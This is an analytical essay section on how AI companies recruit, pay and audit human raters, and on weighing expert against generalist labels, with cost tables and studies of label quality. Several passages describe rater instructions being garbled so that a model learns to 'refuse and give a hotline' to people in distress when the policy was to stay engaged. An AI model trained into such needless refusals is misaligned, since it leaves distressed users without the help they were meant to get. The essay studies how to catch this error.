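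After a breach like this, clients have good reason to tell platforms less about their policies. They might remove the reasons for a rule from the instructions or hide the company's name more carefully. Both steps would protect secrets but make it harder for raters to understand a rule well enough to object to it.

### When the same people rate rival models

A platform that serves several AI companies may send them the same raters, whose mistakes could then affect each company's model. Someone who distrusts one chatbot's answer about self-harm may ask a rival chatbot for a second opinion. If the same psychologists rated both models, agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it appears, as is agreement among raters whose errors are correlated.

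Mercor sells both training data and model evaluations. If similar groups of contractors write the rubrics for training and testing, a model may score well because it has learned their shared taste. A client could avoid this by having a different supplier recruit the people who write its tests.

Sharing raters could have an advantage too. A counsellor who has applied three companies' rules on suicide can compare them and may notice that one rule leaves people without help. Employees of a single company rarely get to make that comparison. But the counsellor may not know which companies wrote the rules, and her contracts may forbid her to describe one client's rule to another, so the companies are unlikely to learn what she noticed.

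### The defence of in-house pools

An AI company can avoid many of these problems by employing raters itself. Its instructions stay inside the organisation, and no competitor can buy a stake in the supplier. Employees can stay long enough to learn what a policy is for, and they can take objections directly to the people who wrote it, as raters did with questions in the InstructGPT team's chat room. The company can also explain its policy in more detail, because it does not have to hide its identity from its raters.

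xAI shows how fragile these advantages can be. It laid off at least 500 of the 1,500 people on its data annotation team in one evening, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*. The team had also lost at least nine of its roughly a dozen managers, as Business Insider's *Leadership changes hit the xAI team training Grok* reports. A tutor who had spent months persuading a manager that a rule was wrong might have had to start again with someone new, if the tutor still had a job.

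Keeping rating in-house also doesn't guarantee secrecy. The public learned what xAI's tutors were being taught only because a training document leaked to a reporter. If a company kept such documents fully secure, outsiders would lack what has so far been their main evidence about its political instructions.

### Ways to restore independence

The easiest remedy is to record dissent separately from the label, using the same two questions that could show whether psychiatrists misread a rule or reject it. The company would compare only the rater's answer about what the rule favours with its gold labels, so an objection could not lower her accuracy score. She could also explain her objection in a comment, which should go to the policy writers without her name and without passing through the manager who decides whether to keep her. If 30 raters independently give the same reason for objecting to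 one rule, the policy writers have a specific objection to investigate.

Such a record still omits the people a company has screened out. In the earlier example, 40 percent of applicants opposed the rule but only 14 percent of the people hired did, so the record would understate the opposition even if everyone were honest. A separately recruited check panel could reveal the difference. An organisation that does not supply the company's ratings would choose the members and pay them regardless of their answers. They would judge the same pairs of answers without calibration or gold labels. If the panel were a random sample of 200 people and 40 percent of them objected, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points, small enough to distinguish that result from the staff's 14 percent.

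Panel members may object to a rule because they have misunderstood it, so they should see the reasons for it and give reasons for their objections. They will probably disagree with each other on political subjects, and the result will not show which side is right. But if xAI had asked such a panel whether its answer on racism should be "a hard yes", it would have learned how contested that verdict was. OpenAI did something similar for a whole policy when it surveyed the public about its *Model Spec*.

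Outside audits of labels are better suited to finding rules that changed before they reached the rater. An auditor would compare a sample of labels with the full policy, the raters' instructions and the gold labels, and would soon notice that "stay engaged" had become "refuse and give a hotline". With 400 randomly chosen labels, a measured error rate of 10 percent would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. But if only 2 percent of labels concern politics, the sample would contain about eight of them, so the auditor would need to draw extra cases on sensitive subjects.

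An audit that only checked labels against internal instructions would have rated xAI's tutors well for following their training document. The auditor would also have to compare those instructions with what the company tells the public, and publish the differences. The audit would be more credible if the company could not dismiss the auditor for an unwelcome finding. Otherwise, the auditor would depend on its client as much as a rating platform does.

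All of these remedies require someone at the company to act on what they reveal. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good. That would give its testers' doubts more weight, although OpenAI would still decide which doubts were serious enough to block a launch. A company could make such a promise easier to check by answering every serious objection in writing before a launch and letting an outside auditor read the objections and answers.

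## What expert and closely supervised ratings cost at scale

A company that wants professional raters, policy writers who answer their questions and outside auditors has to pay for all of them, and it may need a great many ratings. Stiennon and colleagues released about 65,000 comparisons for their 2020 work on summaries, a single narrow task. A behaviour policy covers far more subjects, so the company has to decide which ratings are worth an expert's time.

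### The price of an expert's hour

Mercor alone pays its contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). *The AI Training Rate Card*, which the job board AITraining.jobs compiles from public listings, gives the median hourly rate that each platform advertised in the four weeks to December 4, 2026.

| Work | Lowest platform median | Highest platform median |
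|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 (Invisible) | $180 (Handshake) |
| Law | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | $141 (IXO) |
| Finance and accounting | $18 (Volga Partners) | $180 (Surge) |
| Software and IT | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | $110 (IXO) |
| Safety testing, roles open to US residents | $50 (Mercor) | $150 (AfterQuery) |

Platforms hire in different countries, which explains part of the spread in advertised rates. But even among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertised more than four times the rate of the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. Raters may also receive less than the advertised rate.

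Some specialists cost much more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report of offers up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys and $170 for condensed matter physics experts. Mercor has offered a psychiatry expert up to $350 to write clinical scenarios and judge models' answers to them, according to Al Bayan's *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟*. Applying a rule about people in distress requires similar work. The rate for general tasks, such as reviewing AI search results, was about $50.

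Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* cites average hourly pay of $111 for Mercor's own experts and $31 for AI trainers in general, both from Mercor's website. About two-thirds of Mercor's revenue went to contractors in the first half of 2026, so an hour paid at $111 costs the client about $167. If Mercor kept pay the same and reached the 56 percent margin it forecasts for 2030, that hour would cost about $252.

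The number of hours matters as much as the rate. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mercor's experts write rubrics after consulting other experts in their field. If one expert spends three hours on a rubric and two colleagues spend half an hour each, it costs the client about $670. That is expensive for judging one answer, but if a model then uses the rubric to score a thousand answers to the same prompt, the expert time costs about 67 cents per answer.

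Better models can also slow expert work, because many projects ask for problems that a model gets wrong. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who trains models for Surge, described writing problems that he was sure no model would solve for two years, then watching ChatGPT solve them in half an hour. If half of an expert's problems are too easy, each usable one costs twice as much.

### Scarce people and slow recruitment

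A company may not find enough experts even at these prices. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says demand is three to four times what Mercor can supply, according to Dagens PS. He has a commercial interest in describing his experts as scarce, but Mercor does pay $250 for each successful referral, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*.

Shortages are worse when a task needs two kinds of knowledge. Suppose one person in 200 on a platform has training in crisis care and one in 500 speaks Malay. If the two are unrelated, a platform with 100,000 people will have about one person with both. The company would need at least two such people to detect a disagreement and a third to resolve it.

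Raters hired only for their language skills often earn little, which may make it harder to recruit careful people. Dagens PS cites a report by the Finnish broadcaster Yle that a company promised Swedish-speaking data labellers at least €26 an hour, but workers on LinkedIn described earning as little as €3.

Selecting people takes time too. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) relays an acceptance rate of 1 to 2 percent, at which Mercor would need 17 to 33 hours of its 20-minute interviews for each person it accepted. The platform can afford this because an AI conducts the interviews, but applicants still give up their time. New recruits then have to learn the client's policy.

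### The policy writers' own time

Close supervision also takes time from the people who wrote the rules. Stiennon and colleagues, who answered raters' questions and reviewed their work, reported that their training data took thousands of rater hours and significant researcher time. Because of the expense, they could not collect an equally large set of human-written summaries to test whether training on those worked as well.

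If each rater needs 15 minutes of a policy writer's time a week, forty raters need 10 hours, which one writer could manage. A thousand raters need 250 hours, or more than six full-time jobs. If the writer's time costs $200 an hour, the 15 minutes add $50 to the roughly $1,000 that a client pays for six hours of an expert's work. The company is therefore more likely to run short of people who know what the rule is for than of money to pay them.

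Adding each answer to the written instructions is a better way to save time than training team leads to answer raters' questions, which would put an intermediary back between the writer and the rater.

### When more labels are better than better labels

If raters' mistakes are random, a simple rule of thumb shows how many cheap labels can replace an expert's. Let p be the share of pairs on which a rater picks the right answer. The number of labels needed to learn a pattern with a given precision grows roughly in proportion to

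1 / (2p − 1)²

A perfect rater gives the smallest possible value, 1. At p = 0.5, the rater is guessing at random, and no number of labels is enough. One label from an expert who is right 95 percent of the time is worth about two labels from raters who are right 80 percent of the time, five from raters at 70 percent, or 20 from raters at 60 percent.

Mercor's average expert earns about 3.6 times as much as the average AI trainer. If both work equally fast, a generalist trainer is better value than an expert when generalists are 80 percent accurate, but not when they are 70 percent accurate. The right choice can therefore vary by subject within a single policy. Generalists may well reach 80 percent when judging whether an answer is polite, but not when judging whether it describes a drug interaction correctly.

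### What OpenAI found in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues, working with models far weaker than today's, found that agreement with researchers rose from 72 to 77 percent when they used the majority choice of three raters instead of a single rater's choice.

Three independent judges who were each right 72 percent of the time would do better:

0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28 = 0.81

Raters who make the same mistakes would fall short of this, because three of them provide less information than three independent judges. The researchers' labels were also noisy. The researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time, which fits the earlier estimate that each picked the team's preferred answer on 84 percent of pairs. A rater who agrees with such a researcher 72 percent of the time must pick the team's answer on about 82 percent of pairs. The majority of three such raters would pick it on 92 percent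 of pairs, but would agree with any one researcher only 78 percent of the time.

That is very close to the 77 percent that OpenAI measured, so noise in the researchers' labels could explain most of the shortfall. The estimate is rough because the two agreement rates come from different sets of comparisons. If it is about right, tripling the number of raters cut the error rate by more than half, from 18 to 8 percent.

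Even so, the team usually collected one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons. Doubling the amount of data raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percent, so the three doublings from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000 raised it by little more than 3 percent. Doubling the size of the reward model raised accuracy by about 1.8 percent without new labels. The study did not test whether three labels on each of a third as many comparisons would have trained a better model.

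The third result is that leaving out the labels of workers who agreed less often with the researchers did not help. Labels given with low confidence were less useful, but keeping them was still better than dropping them. This fits the rule of thumb, since a rater who is right 65 percent of the time still contributes about a quarter as much as one who is right 80 percent of the time.

This does not show that companies can stop screening raters, because these raters had already passed a test and the team had dismissed the weakest. The validation labels also came from raters, so a misunderstanding they all shared could have gone unnoticed.

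### Later tests of quantity against quality

Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied the trade-off in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They trained a language model to answer questions with two possible answers, first on cheap labels from a much smaller model and then on correct labels. In the main experiment, a correct label cost $1 and a cheap one cost 10 cents, both in an invented currency. For each budget, they looked for the mixture that produced the most accurate model.

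| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

On a small budget, it was best to buy only cheap labels, because a few dozen correct ones were not enough to train the model well. Buying only correct labels worked best on a large budget, and a mixture worked best in between. At $257, nine in ten labels in the mixture were cheap, but they took up only about half the budget.

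Larger models needed fewer correct labels. GPT-4o-mini answered 92 percent of questions correctly on a test of general knowledge after training on fewer than 20 examples. This is weak evidence that a wealthy company with a large model should buy only expert ratings, because the model had probably already learned much of what these tests covered, and the labels mainly showed it what the task was. Its earlier training gives it no comparable information about how a particular company wants it to treat a person in distress. The cheap labels also contained a small model's errors, which may differ from those of a hurried person.

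In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) compared labels from people with labels from GPT-5.2 on a more contested subject, hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. They trained four small classifiers to recognise this hostility. The scores run from 0 to 1 and give hostile and other comments equal weight.

| Classifier | 3,800 human labels | 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels | 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels |
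|---|---|---|---|
| ModernGBERT | 0.726 | 0.760 | 0.771 |
| gbert-base | 0.735 | 0.736 | 0.759 |
| xlm-r-base | 0.725 | 0.724 | 0.752 |
| german-bert | 0.740 | 0.736 | 0.718 |

Three of the four classifiers did better with the largest set of AI labels than with the human labels. For gbert-base and xlm-r-base, the whole gain came from having more labels, while for ModernGBERT most of it came from switching from human to AI raters. More labels made german-bert worse. AI raters make large sets cheaper, since the 24,774 AI labels cost $28 and the 3,800 human labels cost $316.

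The human figure is probably too high for a single judgement. The study divided its total cost by the number of comments, although 1,200 of them had labels from three to six people. Dividing the $194 total by the 3,800 judgements instead gives about 5 cents each. People took only about 11 seconds per judgement, much less than it takes to read two long chatbot answers.

### Where an expert disagrees with the crowd

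In the German study, six crowdworkers provided the human labels by answering whether each comment referred to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrayed them negatively. An expert then judged 120 comments without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3 percent of them, and on 96.3 percent of those where the crowd was unanimous.

Those percentages imply that the expert disagreed with the majority on 14 comments, and that the crowd had split on at least 10 of these. A company can therefore use disagreement among cheap raters to find where an expert's opinion is likely to matter. The evidence comes from only one expert and one task, and the crowd's questions were unusually clear. When the researchers tried a single broad question in a pilot, agreement was barely above chance.

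Raters can also all agree and be wrong. GPT-5.2 marked comments about border control as hostile 49 percentage points more often than people did, and the other AI labellers in the study made the same mistake. There were too few of these comments to affect the overall scores much, so a company that looked only at those scores would have missed the problem.

### A budget for 10,000 comparisons

These findings suggest a mixed design: generalists judge every pair of answers, and experts see only the disputed ones. Suppose a company needs verdicts on 10,000 pairs about users in distress. A generalist takes three minutes at $30 an hour, so each judgement costs $1.50. An expert takes six minutes at $150 an hour, or $15 per judgement. Generalists choose the answer the policy's authors want on 80 percent of pairs and experts on 95 percent, with independent errors.

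If two generalists judge each pair, both will be right on 64 percent and both wrong on 4 percent. They will disagree on the other 32 percent, and an expert will decide most of those correctly.

| Design | Cost | Correct when errors are random | Correct when generalists have misread the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generalist | $15,000 | 80% | 10% |
| Majority of three generalists | $45,000 | 90% | 3% |
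| Two generalists, expert settles disputes | $78,000 | 94% | 18% |
| Three generalists, expert decides unless they are unanimous | $117,000 | 97% | 26% |
| One expert | $150,000 | 95% | 95% |

When errors are random, two generalists, with an expert to settle their disputes, do almost as well as an expert alone for about half the price. They also finish sooner. Judging every pair would take 1,000 expert hours. Twenty experts who each work six hours a week would need more than eight weeks for that, but less than three weeks to settle only the disputes.

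The last column covers pairs where the generalists' instructions are to "refuse and give a hotline" but the policy is to stay engaged. Nine in ten generalists choose the refusal. A majority vote makes the result worse because it discards the few correct ratings. Experts can't correct most of these errors, because two generalists usually agree on the wrong answer and the pair never reaches an expert.

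The same thing happens when a company averages scores. If a shared misreading shifts every score by b, and each rater's random errors have a variance of s², the expected squared error of an average of n scores is

b² + s²/n

With b and s² both equal to 1, one rater gives an error of 2, ten give 1.1 and a hundred give 1.01. Adding raters reduces only the s² term, so someone has to correct the instructions to reduce the b term.

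The company can find such a misreading cheaply by sending experts a random sample of the pairs on which generalists agree. Suppose the generalists have misread the rule on 1,000 of the 10,000 pairs. Two generalists will agree on about 6,900 pairs, and checking 5 percent of these costs about $5,200. Roughly 40 of the sampled pairs will show the same wrongful refusal, enough for the people who wrote the policy to recognise a pattern. If the company can identify the affected pairs, it can correct the instructions and repeat those ratings for about $7,800. The whole project then costs about $89,000, much less than using experts throughout.

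This works only if the experts have the full policy. A psychiatrist costs ten times as much as a generalist but might also approve the refusals if given the same faulty summary.

At these accuracy rates, the mixed design of two generalists and an expert is cheaper than an expert alone only if an expert's judgement costs more than about three times as much as a generalist's. An expert who works quickly could cost little enough per judgement to remove the saving.

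The design also doesn't suit subjects on which generalists are usually wrong. In the earlier example about lithium and ibuprofen, 65 percent of untrained raters preferred the friendly but dangerous answer. Two of them would both choose it 42 percent of the time, and the pharmacist would never see those cases. The company should send questions about drug interactions straight to a pharmacist, even when its generalists confidently agree on the answer.
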